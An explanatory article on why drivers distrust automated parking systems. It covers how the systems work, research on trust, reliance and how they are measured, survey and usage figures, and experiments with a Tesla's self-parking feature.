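# Why drivers distrust automated parking, and whether understanding its limits restores trust

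## What does automated parking do, and what does it mean to trust it?

Automated parking finds or accepts a parking space and steers the car into it. Newer versions also brake, accelerate and change gear. Carmakers sell it under their own names, such as Active Park Assist (Ford), Park Assist Pilot (Volvo) and Autopark (Tesla). Its classic use is parallel parking, which means backing into a gap between two cars along a kerb. In Ford's *Harris Poll* (2009), a press release for the feature's launch on some 2010 models, 31% of American drivers said they avoided parallel parking whenever possible, and 69% thought a system that did the steering would be a must or at least nice to have. But people can want such a system without trusting it. In another survey, 72% said they would not trust one to park their car.

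To see what those people were turning down, it helps to follow one manoeuvre from start to finish.

### One parallel-parking manoeuvre

The driver presses a button and drives slowly past the row of parked cars, parallel to it and, according to Ford's instructions, about 3 feet (0.9 m) away. The car searches the passenger side unless the driver signals the other way. Its sensors send out pulses of ultrasound and time the echoes, which return quickly alongside a parked vehicle but late or not at all at a gap. The echoes therefore change at the start and end of a gap, and the distance the car travels between those two changes gives the gap's length.

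Ultrasound works well at short range, and some cars add cameras, which can pick out painted lines and signs. Cameras have trouble with glare, deep shadow and dirty lenses (Olmos Medina, Maradey Lázaro and colleagues, 2025, *An Overview of Autonomous Parking Systems*). A car with only ultrasound just measures objects, so it cannot tell a legal space from a driveway entrance. The driver has to judge that while also driving and watching the traffic.

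If the gap is long enough, a tone sounds and a message appears on the screen. Ford's *Active Park Assist* (2012), a marketing sheet, put the minimum at 1.2 times the length of the car, compared with 1.4 to 1.5 times for a Toyota rival. Tesla also requires that the car can calculate a path into the space before displaying it, which may fail on a narrow street where the nose would swing into the next lane. Ford's troubleshooting page lists more reasons the system might not offer a space: the car passed less than 2 feet or more than 5 feet from it, the car was going faster than 22 mph, snow covered the sensors, or the battery had recently been disconnected. A driver who sees no offer may not know which of these reasons applies.

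Next, the driver confirms that the car should park. The driver stops, keeps a foot on the brake and lets go of the steering wheel. In Ford's steering-only version, the driver then selects reverse. In the fuller version, Active Park Assist 2.0, the driver selects neutral, holds down the parking button and then releases the brake. Letting go of the button stops the car, so the driver has to keep confirming for as long as the car moves. In a Tesla Model S, the driver confirms with a single press of a button on the steering wheel.

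The car also has to compute a path. The simplest path has two arcs of equal radius. The first turns the tail towards the kerb and the second straightens the car. If each arc has radius *R* and turns the car through an angle *θ*, the car ends up 2*R*(1 − cos *θ*) to the side and 2*R* sin *θ* further back. Suppose the car is 1.8 m wide and starts 0.9 m out from parked cars of the same width. It must move 2.7 m sideways, so with *R* = 5 m, each arc must turn it about 43°, and it ends up about 6.8 m further back. In a tight gap, a corner of the car would hit something before the second arc was complete, so the software plans several shorter moves, back and forth.

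The driver takes no part in this calculation, which depends on accurate measurement. An error in locating the space can put the path through an obstacle, according to *Robust Parking Path Planning with Error-Adaptive Sampling under Perception Uncertainty*. Ford says a car can end up badly placed because of an irregular kerb, a neighbouring car that moves after the scan, or a parked truck with a high bed.

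Then the car moves, and an electric motor in the power steering turns the wheel. With a steering-only system, the driver still works the accelerator and brake, and changes gear when a chime sounds. Volvo's *Using Park Assist Pilot* advises waiting until the wheel has turned fully before driving off. In fuller versions, the car also shifts, brakes and accelerates. Ford's instructions describe version 2.0 this way, but the numbered steps for that same version tell the driver to control speed with the pedals and to expect several gear changes, so even a careful reader may not know who is supposed to brake.

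The sensors keep measuring distances while the car parks. If they detect a vehicle or pedestrian in its path, Volvo's car brakes to a stop, and the driver chooses on the display whether to cancel or resume. But Volvo's *Limitations of Park Assist Pilot* warns that the sensors have blind spots and that the front of the car may swing out towards oncoming traffic. The driver must watch for both. The driver can step in at any moment, but the effect of the same action varies between cars. Pressing the brake only slows a Ford, while in a Tesla Model 3 it cancels the manoeuvre.

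At the end, the car stops and displays a message that parking is complete. But Volvo tells drivers that they may still have to correct the position, and that only they can judge whether the car is properly parked.

### Four versions, three levels

Engineers grade such systems from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation), using the scale in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The level depends on how the design divides the driving tasks between person and machine: steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, and bringing the car to safety when something fails.

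| Version | Steering | Speed | Watching for hazards | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering-only assist | Car | Driver | Driver, with limited help from the car | 1 |
| Full control, driver in the seat | Car | Car | Driver, with limited help from the car | 2 |
| Remote parking | Car | Car | Driver, usually from outside | 2 |
| Valet parking without supervision | Car | Car | Car | 4 |

Remote parking is no more advanced on this scale than automated parking supervised from the driver's seat, though it often seems so because nobody need be in the car. In SAE International's example, a driver gets out near the space and holds down a button on the key fob while the car parks, then releases it to stop the car when a dog walks into its path. The feature is Level 2 because the person notices the dog and responds to it, and it would still be Level 2 if that person were sitting in the back seat.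 ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Partially-automated parking systems (PAPS)* (2023), an international standard, likewise covers supervision both from the driver's seat and remotely, provided the car stays within the remote driver's line of sight.

In unsupervised valet parking, the user leaves the car near a car park and sends it to find a space, and the car must handle obstacles such as a dog by itself. Germany's transport authority approved the first such system for commercial use in 2022, for a single garage at Stuttgart Airport (Autocar Professional, *Mercedes-Benz and Bosch driverless parking system gets approval for commercial use*, 2022). According to Bosch's announcement, *World first*, only certain Mercedes S-Class and EQS cars could use it.

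The levels describe how designers intended a system to be used, regardless of how people use it. Someone who reads messages while a Level 2 system backs into a space is still the driver, and is neglecting that role. At Level 2, the manufacturer invites drivers to rely on the car's steering and distance measurement but warns them not to rely on it to notice a dog. A driver who says "I don't trust it to park" may therefore misunderstand the system or understand it fairly precisely.

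### Trust and reliance

Research on automation mostly uses the definition that the engineers Lee and See proposed in *Trust in automation* (2004), where trust is defined as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve their goal in a situation where they are uncertain and could be harmed. In parking, the driver's goal is to get the car into the space undamaged. The possible harms include a scraped bumper, embarrassment in front of waiting drivers, and an injured pedestrian. A driver who was certain that the car would stop before hitting the one behind would not need to trust it.

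Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system act without taking over. Lee and See distinguish it from trust using a model from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour unless something prevents it. A driver may trust the system but not use it because setting it up takes longer than parking by hand, or because they are good at parking and enjoy it. Low use alone is therefore rather weak evidence of distrust.

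Lee and See also divide the information that trust is based on into three kinds. Performance is what the system has done so far, process is how it works, and purpose is what its designers built it to do. Someone who has only watched a car park itself a few times knows about its performance, and an explanation of how the sensors measure the gap adds information about process. Lee and See take from research on trust between people the idea that trust based on several kinds of information is steadier than trust based on one. If that also holds for cars, it gives some reason to expect explanations to help, though steadier trust is not necessarily better justified.

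Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the standard terms for relying on automation too little or too much. Disuse is leaving a system unused, or overriding it, when it would have done the job well. They identified false alarms as a common cause, and a parking system that keeps stopping for tufts of grass would presumably have the same effect. Misuse, or over-reliance, is leaving a system to act, or failing to watch it, when it needs a person to step in.

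Calibrated trust avoids both errors by matching what the system can do. Matching on average is not enough, and Lee and See add two requirements. The first is resolution, which means that large differences in capability should produce large differences in trust. The second is specificity, which means trusting particular functions in particular circumstances. A driver with specific trust might let the car steer but still watch for children, and might be relaxed when parking between two hatchbacks but wary beside a flatbed truck. In *Trust in automated vehicles*, Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) complain that some researchers still aim for as much trust as possible, whatever the technology, and argue that they should aim for calibration.

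To calibrate trust in this way, a driver needs a mental model of what the system does, how it does it and where it fails. Walker and colleagues describe this model as starting from hearsay, the media and perhaps the manual, then changing with use. They would measure experience by the variety of situations a driver has met rather than by time or distance. A driver who has parked a hundred times between ordinary cars has learned nothing about how the system handles a flatbed truck. They also cite a study in which drivers using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a set gap to the car ahead, gradually forgot the limits they had read about but never met on the road. Drivers of self-parking cars could forget in the same way, though that study did not test parking.

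### Measuring trust

Researchers can't observe trust directly, so they infer it, most often from a questionnaire on which people rate their agreement with statements about the system. Questionnaires are cheap and address the attitude itself. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, see two weaknesses in how researchers use them: many write their own questions without validating them, and a single rating can't show how trust changes from moment to moment. Answers given before the first ride reflect a person's general readiness to trust and whatever they have heard about the system, while answers given afterwards reflect what the car did.

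A second method is to count how often the driver intervenes by braking, steering or cancelling during a manoeuvre, as experimenters have done with a self-parking Tesla. This records what people do when the car could be damaged, but the counts are hard to interpret. Volvo's *Park Pilot Assist* lists several reasons to stop a manoeuvre: the driver wants to finish it themselves, the car is already well enough placed, or the driver is worried about safety. Only the last clearly points to distrust, and a log of brake presses doesn't show which reason the driver had.

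Researchers can also measure trust by tracking gaze, on the reasoning that a person who trusts the car will check on it less. This measure is hard to interpret for parking, because drivers are supposed to check. Tesla tells Model 3 drivers to keep looking around the car and to follow the instructions on the touchscreen. A driver who does both is following the manual, and may trust the car as much as it deserves. Long looks at the screen could equally come from curiosity or a confusing display.

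These measures can disagree even when none of them is faulty. In Kohn and colleagues' scheme, questionnaires can capture the attitude and the beliefs behind it, whereas behaviour comes later and is also influenced by perceived risk. A driver who rates the system six out of seven may still hover over the brake because the car behind is expensive, while one who rates it two may let it finish because the experimenter is in the passenger seat and the car belongs to someone else. But some disagreement does come from poor instruments. Walker and colleagues judge that methods for quantifying trust often fall short on objectivity, reliability and validity.

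### A worked example

In this example, which uses an invented failure rate, three drivers each let the same system attempt the same 100 parking manoeuvres. Without intervention, the car would scrape something in 10 of them and park properly in the other 90. A driver who intervenes always prevents the scrape.

| | Driver A | Driver B | Driver C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 55 | 15 | 4 |
| Needed interventions, out of 10 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
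| Scrapes that still happen | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Needless interventions, out of 90 | 46 (51%) | 6 (7%) | 2 (2%) |

Driver A prevents nine scrapes but also interrupts half of the manoeuvres that were going well, which is disuse. Driver B prevents the same nine and hardly ever interrupts a good manoeuvre. Driver C almost never intervenes and has eight scrapes as a result, which is over-reliance. B and C both rely on the car far more than A does, but only B is better than A at judging when to rely on it.

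C makes 10 mistakes to A's 47, counting needless interventions and missed scrapes equally. Compared with A, C makes 44 fewer needless interventions but has seven more scrapes. That is an improvement only if a scrape is less than about six times as bad as an unnecessary dab at the brake, and few car owners would rate a scrape that low.

Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell two cases apart from their readiness to act. Its usual index of that ability, *d′*, compares how often someone intervenes when it is needed with how often they do so when it is not, and zero means no ability to tell the cases apart. It is about 1.3 for A, 1.2 for C and 2.8 for B. A and C are about equally poor at recognising a manoeuvre that is going wrong, but A steps in at the slightest doubt and C almost never does. Reassurance alone could make A behave like C, but to match B, either driver would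 have to learn which manoeuvres fail.

Judged only by the number of interventions, C would seem the most trusting of the three, and a questionnaire might well give the same result. Neither measure would show the eight scrapes. With real drivers, the bottom row of the table is also hard to fill in, because once a driver has braked, nobody finds out whether the car would have hit anything. Experimenters can get round this by staging failures at known moments or by using recorded sensor data to work out where the car was heading. Surveys and sales figures can't show whether an intervention was needed.

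## How many drivers distrust automated parking, and how many use it?

In a survey published in September 2015 by AAA, the American motoring organisation, 72% of drivers said they would not trust a car to park itself. About one in four said they would, and nearly 80% were confident of their own parallel parking. According to Autoblog's *Drivers are better off letting cars park themselves* (2015), 86% of men and 71% of women felt confident, while 72% of both sexes distrusted the technology. AAA announced these results alongside track tests in which the cars parked better than the drivers, and CBS News, in *Would you trust your car to park itself?*, called the drivers' suspicions "likely misplaced".

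AAA's press release, as Insurance Journal printed it, gives neither the number of respondents nor the wording of the question. The sample size probably matters little. A similar AAA survey published in March 2016 had 1,832 respondents, according to FenderBender's *Most Consumers Still Uneasy About Self-Driving Cars* (2016), and AAA (2017) surveyed 1,012 adults, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points. Even with 300 respondents, the margin would have been about 5 points, and a clear majority would still have said no.

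The wording of AAA's question matters more. About 97% of respondents said either that they would trust the car or that they would not, so AAA seems to have offered only yes or no, perhaps with an "unsure" option. The "no" answers therefore probably include both drivers who would never let a computer steer and drivers who would first like to see it work twice.

Respondents may also have had different systems in mind. The cars in AAA's tests steered while the driver worked the pedals, but a question about a car that parks itself could equally suggest an empty car. In *Think You Can Park Better Than a Machine?*, Schmitz (2015) asked 16 editors at the car-shopping site Cars.com, many of whom had used such systems, whether they would trust one, and 13 said yes. One of the 13, Kelsey Mays, would trust one only from inside the car and with some way to stop it, not while walking away as the car parked.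 Mays could therefore have been counted as trusting or distrusting in AAA's survey, depending on how the question was worded.

CBS News described automated parking as available in several models, mostly from luxury brands, so most of AAA's respondents had probably never used it and were probably answering largely from hearsay.

### What others made of the figure

AAA's undated web page *Self-Parking Technology vs. American Drivers* gives a different figure, putting the share of drivers who would not trust the technology at "nearly 80 percent". The page repeats the 2015 test results, including the 81% fewer kerb strikes, so it almost certainly refers to the same survey. But if a quarter of drivers would trust the car, at most 75% can distrust it. The press release uses "nearly 80 percent" for drivers who were confident of their own parking, so somebody probably mixed up the two groups.

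The trade magazine FleetOwner went further in *Self-parking technology* (2015), whose headline continued "it works, but drivers avoid it". The AAA results in the article covered trust and confidence but included no figure for use, and drivers whose cars lack the feature can't be said to avoid it.

Schmitz wrote that only one in four drivers would trust a machine to park, and attributed this to drivers' confidence in their own parking. That explanation may well be true of many people, but AAA's figures don't establish it. The share of confident drivers was 15 points higher among men than women, yet men and women distrusted the system equally. If confidence were the main source of distrust, men should have distrusted it more. However, women may have been warier of the technology, which could have offset the effect of men's greater confidence. In AAA's 2017 survey, 85% of women and 69% of men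 said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. Comparing confident and unconfident drivers of the same sex would help settle this, but the release doesn't include that comparison.

### Wanting help with parking

A month before AAA's announcement, the market research company J.D. Power published a survey of new-car owners that appears far more favorable to the technology. Korosec (2015), in *Self-parking tech vs. drivers*, reports that 39% of them did not want an automatic parking system in their next car, so up to 61% wanted one or had no strong view. The contrast with AAA's 72% partly reflects the difference between people who had just bought a new car and drivers in general. It also reflects the different questions asked, since people can want such a system without trusting it.

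In the same survey, 82% wanted parking assistance that leaves the driver in manual control. If the same owners answered both questions, at least 21% of them wanted assistance but rejected automation. These owners object to giving up control, or perhaps to paying for more than they need, so a better sensor might not change their minds.

A newer result for driving on the road is consistent with this. CarPro's *Cadillac Tops JD Power 2026 Power Automotive Technology Satisfaction Study* (2026) reports that American owners gave higher ratings to systems that require hands on the wheel than to hands-free ones, although the hands-free systems do more and had slightly fewer problems. J.D. Power's Doron Hikry suggested that owners may be more comfortable with systems that "clearly assist the driver". It is unclear whether the same holds for parking, where speeds are low and the manoeuvre lasts seconds.

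Ford disputed AAA's findings. In the Fox Business article *AAA: Drivers Are Leery of Self-Parking Cars*, a Ford spokesperson said consumers had embraced the feature and cited a poll that Penn Schoen Berland had carried out for the company. Of 1,000 younger consumers (Generations Y and Z), 65% said they would be more likely to buy a vehicle with technology that would help them parallel park. This is a weak reply to AAA, because the poll left out older drivers, "help" could mean no more than a rear camera, and being more likely to buy a car with the technology doesn't mean trusting it. The result does fit with J.D. Power's 82%, though, in that help with parking is popular when the question doesn't mention letting the car take over.

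AAA's later surveys can't show whether distrust of parking has fallen since 2015, because they group self-parking with automatic emergency braking, adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping. In AAA's *Three-Quarters of Americans “Afraid” to Ride in a Self-Driving Vehicle* (2016), 61% of drivers wanted at least one of the four on their next vehicle, which would include anyone who wanted only emergency braking. A year later, 59% wanted such technology, 25% did not and 16% were undecided.

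### Owners are more trusting

In the 2016 survey, drivers whose cars had these features were on average 75% more likely to trust them than drivers whose cars did not. AAA's *Many Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self Driving Vehicles* reports a difference of about 68% in a later survey. These are relative differences, and they sound larger than they are. If a quarter of drivers without automated parking trust it, and owners are 75% more likely to, then about 44% of owners trust it, which is still a minority. This is only a rough estimate, because the 75% is an average over four features.

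AAA's 2016 release concludes that experience leads to trust. That may be right, but people who already trust a technology are also more likely to pay for it, and a survey that compares owners with everyone else can't separate the two effects. The Cars.com editors were much more trusting than AAA's respondents, but that comparison has a similar problem, because people who dislike car technology seldom become reviewers of it.

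*Trust in Autonomous Vehicles* (Dikmen and Burns, 2017) reports a survey of Tesla owners about Autopilot, the car's driving system, and Summon, its remote parking feature. These owners trusted Summon highly, and the more they thought they knew about it, the more they trusted it. This is consistent with the idea that explaining a system builds trust in it, but doesn't establish it, because the owners rated their own knowledge. Someone who has watched Summon work many times may feel well informed without being able to name any object it fails to detect. The link could also run the other way, if owners who trust Summon use it more and so come to feel that they know it. Tesla buyers in 2017 were also not typical of the drivers AAA had surveyed two years earlier.

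The low figure for trust comes from people who mostly lacked the feature, and the high one from people who had bought an unusually ambitious version of it. There is better information on how many ordinary owners use the feature than on how many trust it.

### How many owners use it

Chowanetz (2019) reported in *Mobility Disruptors* that, in J.D. Power's 2018 annual survey of American new-car owners about the technology in their cars, 47% of those who knew they had automatic parking had never tried it and another 8% had stopped using it. *AI-Based Technologies Improve Customer Experience but Present New Challenges* (2025), J.D. Power's announcement on an American survey of 76,230 owners, gives no result for automated parking, and neither does CarPro's account of the 2026 survey.

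In February 2024 Ford said that "very, very few" people used its automatic parallel parking, and that it would drop the feature and save about $60 a car. Most drivers had liked the idea in Ford's 2009 launch poll. Ford's phrase doesn't give a usage rate, and a company explaining a cost cut has good reason to stress how little customers will miss. Still, Ford had advertised the feature for about fifteen years, and probably wouldn't have dropped it if a large share of its customers used it.

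Ford's statement is compatible with J.D. Power's finding that 45% of owners had tried the feature and not given it up. J.D. Power counts a driver who uses automatic parking twice a year as a user, but a carmaker tracking how often people press the button would record almost no use from that driver. Many American drivers park in a driveway at home and a marked bay at work, so they may seldom need to parallel park.

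Suppose one in twenty buyers used automated parking, a rate invented for this example. At $60 per car, Ford would have been spending $1,200 for each driver who used it. A carmaker could drop the feature because of that cost even if every customer trusted it completely.

J.D. Power's *The use of advanced technologies among vehicle owners is slightly increasing* (2025), based on a survey of 20,101 owners in Japan, reports that only 24% wanted remote parking in their next car, the third-lowest result in the survey. Remote parking scored 767 out of 1,000 on an index that combines owners' ratings with the problems they report, while the best feature scored 839. J.D. Power advised carmakers to reconsider or eliminate remote parking, and had given similar advice in *Focus on Improving Existing Vehicle Advanced Technologies in Japan* (2024).

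J.D. Power's Japanese-language announcement, *J.D. パワー 2025 年日本自動車テクノロジーエクスペリエンス（TXI）調査* (2025), reports that the share of owners who had ever used a feature ranged from 61% to 95% across 16 features. It has no separate figure for remote parking, but if remote parking was one of the 16, at least 61% of the Japanese owners who had it had tried it. That would suggest that demand is not this low simply because most owners had never tried the feature, and that its poor score comes from a fairly broad group of users who were not much impressed.

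A comparison with dashboard cameras helps explain the lack of demand for remote parking. In the 2024 survey, dashboard cameras scored only 773, sixteenth of 18 features, largely because owners found them hard to understand or use. Yet 59% wanted one in their next car, so owners will evidently put up with an awkward device if they want what it does. Remote parking scored nearly the same a year later but lacked that demand, which suggests that owners are less interested in what it does.

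More Chinese owners have the feature, but as a group they don't value it highly. In J.D. Power's *Automotive Tech Experience Index in China Reaches New High* (2025), remote parking entered the "majority" category, meaning it had spread well beyond early adopters. This shows how widespread the feature is, but shows little about whether owners trust it or how often they use it. J.D. Power's *Overall Tech Experience Index in China Continues to Climb* (2026), based on surveys of nearly 33,000 owners, listed automated parking among the features that owners as a whole considered low in value or unlikely to make them buy again. Buyers born after 2000 found it much more appealing, but they were also among the least tolerant of technology that works badly. Their main complaints about car technology in general were that it was unstable and inaccurate.

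### Why owners leave it unused

J.D. Power found that 55% of Americans whose cars had automatic parking had never used it or had stopped. More than a third of these non-users said they did not need it, and 28% said they did not know how to use it. Those groups make up at least 18% and about 15% of all owners with the feature. If each person gave only one reason, all other reasons, including distrust, account for at most about a fifth of owners. If people could give several reasons, distrust might be more common.

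Some non-use has nothing to do with trust. CarPro reports that 35% of American owners whose cars have a separate screen for the front passenger have never tried it. A passenger screen can't damage the car, so these owners presumably never got round to using it or saw no point. The comparison with the 47% who had never tried automatic parking is rough, because the features and years differ, but it suggests that many owners would never try automated parking even if they trusted it.

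Difficulty turning the system on is another obstacle. AAA acknowledges on an undated page that some of the systems it tested were complicated to use, and Chowanetz concluded from owners' comments that the systems were not yet easy enough to engage. Only half of the owners in the 2018 survey had learned the feature through their dealer, while others worked it out alone or used manuals and third-party sources. Drivers are unlikely to try to learn the controls while other cars wait behind them. They may well also find the system slow in that situation. AAA's tests timed it as 10% faster than parking by hand, but on a closed course with nobody waiting.

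The best figures on drivers' confidence in their own skill again come from AAA's bundle of four features. Among drivers who did not want any of the features in 2016, 84% said they trusted their own driving skills more than the technology, 60% thought it too new and unproven, 57% did not want to pay extra, 50% did not know enough about it and 45% found it annoying. FenderBender reported the 84% as if it applied to everyone in the survey, but the drivers who did not want the features were at most four in ten, so the true share of all drivers is about a third or less.

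These percentages add up to nearly 300, so most people had several reasons. They are also reasons for not buying, and some no longer apply after the purchase. An owner who has already paid for automated parking, for example, saves no money by ignoring it. Even the 84% reflects more than distrust. A driver who thinks the car would park well nine times in ten, but that they would do so every time, trusts the car a good deal and still has no reason to use it. Jennifer Geiger, another of the Cars.com editors, trusted the technology but thought it "kind of silly" because she saw learning to parallel park as a rite of passage.

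Drivers who distrust the system may also give other reasons for not using it. A driver who is nervous about it can park by hand without trouble and truthfully tell J.D. Power that they don't need it. One owner in the 2018 survey said the dealer should have demonstrated the feature, which sounds like a complaint about training. But the same owner also called it startling at first, and said the dashboard instructions were clear "when you get up the guts to try it".

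## What do drivers do the first times a car parks itself?

Drivers who let a Tesla Model X park itself took back control in more than half of their first trials, and far less often in later ones. Tenhundfeld, de Visser and colleagues (2020) reported this in *Trust and Distrust of Automated Parking in a Tesla Model X*, an experiment from the United States Air Force Academy. These drivers were sitting in a real car as it moved towards something it could hit, whereas most of AAA's respondents were judging a feature they had probably never used.

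The feature was Autopark, which steers, brakes, accelerates and changes gear while the driver supervises. Each driver did a series of parking manoeuvres and could let the car finish or take over. The researchers counted takeovers as interventions and treated them as a sign of distrust.

Kohn and colleagues, who use the Academy's parking research as their example of this measure, justify it with earlier work on people supervising pasteurisation controllers. That work suggested that operators prefer manual control but dislike switching between manual and automatic, so someone who switches mid-task must distrust the machine enough to overcome that dislike. The dislike is probably weaker in a parking car, where the driver's foot is already near the brake and the manoeuvre will be over in seconds.

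Tenhundfeld later said in the University of Alabama in Huntsville's *The future of robots* that people "don't like to relinquish control", but that they intervened less once the system was less novel and had started to meet their expectations. Fading novelty and met expectations are different explanations. A driver who has merely got used to the wheel turning by itself will stop braking even if the car parks badly, while a driver who has learned what to expect will brake only when the car does something unexpected. If the car usually parks well, interventions will fall in the same way for both drivers.

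### Which drivers trusted the car

Four things helped predict how much a driver trusted the car, though none is simple to interpret: willingness to take risks, self-confidence, the errors the driver noticed, and the share of trials in which the driver intervened.

Drivers can always park the car themselves, so their self-confidence affects whether they let it finish. Kohn and colleagues take from the pasteurisation research the rule that people rely on a machine when they trust it more than their own ability to do the job. Two drivers might both rate their own parking at 6 out of 7, while one rates the car at 5 and the other at 3. If a few clean manoeuvres add two points to each rating of the car, then by this rule the first driver, who now rates it at 7, stops taking over, while the second, who rates it at 5, carries on as before. A steep fall in interventions could therefore come from a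 small change in attitude among drivers who were already close to letting the car finish.

How often drivers intervene may also depend on their willingness to take risks. Kohn and colleagues point out that people sometimes take a risk purely as a gamble, without trusting their partner. A bold driver and a cautious one might both think the car has a one-in-twenty chance of scraping something, but only the cautious one would brake. Counting interventions would then make the bold driver look more trusting.

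The errors drivers noticed depended partly on what each driver considered an error. Halfway through a correct parallel-parking manoeuvre, the car is at a steep angle with its tail towards the kerb. A driver who doesn't know that a second arc will straighten it could easily think it has gone wrong. *Automation Anxiety*, an article for the parking trade by Zhang, a human factors researcher at Pennsylvania State University, lists slow movement and an unfamiliar parking style among the reasons people hesitate to use these systems. Understanding could therefore raise trust by changing which movements look like mistakes, even if the car parks no better. But distrust could also lead drivers to notice more errors, because suspicious drivers watch more closely.

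The share of trials in which a driver intervenes is hard to interpret as a predictor, because intervening also stops the driver from seeing what the car can do. Someone who takes over in five manoeuvres out of ten sees the car finish only five. If completed manoeuvres build trust, the least trusting drivers get the least reassurance. A driver who always brakes at the same point never finds out what the car would do next. This may well describe some of the owners who tried automatic parking once or twice and gave it up, though J.D. Power's figures can't confirm it.

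### Did understanding cause the trust?

The drivers also answered open-ended questions, and those who understood the car's actions said they trusted it more. Tenhundfeld and colleagues suggested that short tutorials could reduce people's initial distrust. This is the main support in parking research for the idea that explaining a system restores trust, and other writers have relied on it rather heavily.

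Zhang summarizes the result cautiously, saying only that drivers who know little about how such a feature works may strongly distrust it at first. *Park4U Mate* (2021), a design paper that proposes a digital assistant for automated parking, cites the experiment for the stronger claim that drivers who understand a system's operation and decisions are "much more likely to trust it", and that this increases acceptance. A reader would naturally take this to mean that explaining the system to people makes them trust the car.

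Each additional trial gave a driver both more practice and another chance to work out what the car was doing, so the experiment didn't show that understanding increased trust. A driver who had watched several successful manoeuvres would trust the car more because it had worked, and would also be better able to describe what it did, even if that understanding contributed nothing to the trust.

Trust may also produce a feeling of understanding. After a car parks neatly, a relaxed driver may say its movements made sense, while a tense driver may call the same movements baffling. The answers are self-reported, and a driver who says "I understood what it was doing" may be unable to say what the sensors would miss. People also answer open-ended questions with whatever comes to mind, so a driver who wrote about the car's speed rather than about understanding the car may have understood it just as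 well.

Dikmen and Burns found that Tesla owners' trust in Autopilot and Summon had increased over time. Trust was associated with frequent use, ease of learning and self-rated knowledge, so, as in the experiment, it is hard to separate the influence of knowledge from that of experience.

Researchers could separate the effects of practice and understanding with four groups of new drivers. Two groups would get an accurate explanation of the manoeuvre, and two would get an equally long talk about something irrelevant, such as the car's sound system. Within each pair, one group would then watch the car park once and the other ten times. If explanation builds trust, the informed drivers should trust the car more than the uninformed ones after the same number of manoeuvres. If only practice does, trust should depend only on the number of manoeuvres. Tenhundfeld and colleagues gave no group a tutorial,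 so their advice about tutorials is a reasonable hypothesis that their experiment did not test.

### Hearing about it and seeing it

Tenhundfeld, de Visser and colleagues had come closer to testing the effect of instruction a year earlier. *Calibrating Trust in Automation Through Familiarity With the Autoparking Feature of a Tesla Model X* (2019) compared drivers who only heard how to use Autopark with drivers who saw it demonstrated. Those who only heard about it intervened significantly more at first, but their interventions fell quickly and the difference between the groups disappeared.

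This study gives better evidence of cause than the open-ended answers do, because the researchers decided which kind of introduction each driver got. But the cause it identifies is a demonstration, which in Lee and See's terms supplies information about performance, since the driver sees the car succeed, and some about process, since the driver sees the order of its movements. A spoken account can describe the process but gives the listener no direct evidence that it works. Drivers who heard the spoken account were more distrustful than those who saw the demonstration, which is slightly discouraging for the idea that an explanation in the manual could restore trust. The study doesn't show that the spoken account was useless, however, because it had no third group that received neither introduction.

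A demonstration may help no more than one practice run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers intervene in 60% of first manoeuvres, and that the rate on the *n*th manoeuvre is 60% divided by *n*. If seeing a demonstration has the same effect as sitting through one manoeuvre, drivers who saw one would intervene in 30% of their first manoeuvres.

| Manoeuvre | Heard only | Saw a demonstration | Gap in percentage points |
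|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 30% | 30 |
| Second | 30% | 20% | 10 |
| Third | 20% | 15% | 5 |
| Fourth | 15% | 12% | 3 |

These numbers reproduce the Academy group's finding, a large gap at first that soon closes, without understanding playing any role. The closing of the gap is also hard to interpret. With 20 drivers in each group, the standard error of the gap on the third manoeuvre would be about 12 percentage points, too large to tell whether the demonstration had a small lasting benefit of, say, 5 points or none at all.

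The curve in the table is a power law, in which the first few repetitions bring most of the change. *Specific Feedback Matters* (2019) found that trust in automated driving grew along such a curve and then stabilised, but only when people received feedback that matched the situation. Trust did not grow when the feedback was non-specific, because people could neither explain nor predict the errors caused by the limits of the system and its sensors.

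That seems to conflict with the parking result, where the drivers who had only heard about Autopark soon caught up. The reason may be how often drivers saw the system fail. If a car mostly parks well, each success is reassuring whether or not the driver knows how the car did it. If it sometimes fails for no apparent reason, more practice only exposes the driver to more unexplained failures. If so, understanding matters most when a system makes mistakes, and an experiment with few mistakes will underestimate the value of understanding. This explanation is speculative, since the two studies also differed in many other ways. Studies that train people on other driving automation, such as *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars* (2020), also report better-calibrated trust after interactive practice, which again combines using the system with understanding it.

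### What fewer interventions can show

Drivers' attitudes seem to change when they first use automation, so the fall in interventions is unlikely to be a change in behaviour alone. *Acceptance and Trust* (2023) measured 31 people's trust and mistrust before and after their first drive with an automated vehicle in real traffic. Average trust rose from 4.84 to 6.12, a large effect, and average mistrust fell from 2.55 to 2.03. The study covered driving on the road rather than parking and had no comparison group, but such a large change after one drive makes the Academy's quick fall in interventions more believable.

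Trust rose by 1.28 points, while mistrust fell by only 0.52. Trust scores also became less spread out, while mistrust scores became slightly more so. Perhaps a few drivers came to like the car overall but developed a particular worry about it. Kohn and colleagues cite the Academy's parking research for the related suggestion that distrust may be partly independent of trust, and that measuring distrust may be more sensitive than using the usual trust scales.

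The 2019 study tried to build such a measure by combining the number of interventions with the car's distance from a trash can that stood beside the parking space and served as the reference point. Distance adds information that a count alone lacks, because a driver who brakes while the car is still well clear of an obstacle presumably distrusts it more than one who waits until the last moment.

But people also differ in how much room they like. *The interaction between perceived safety and perceived usefulness in automated parking* (2023) examined how much distance a car should keep from its surroundings and found that people felt less safe when the car parked as efficiently as possible. Some participants felt gradually safer as the distance increased, while for others the feeling changed at a threshold distance. A driver with a threshold might brake at the same point every time, even when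 fairly sure that the car would stop by itself. That driver could also get used to smaller gaps over a session and brake less without learning anything about the sensors.

The researchers also tracked where drivers looked, and found that drivers spent less time monitoring the centre display as the session went on. The 2019 paper suggests that this could be another sign of falling distrust. But the drivers might equally have decided that the mirrors and windows showed them more than the screen did, or have been getting bored.

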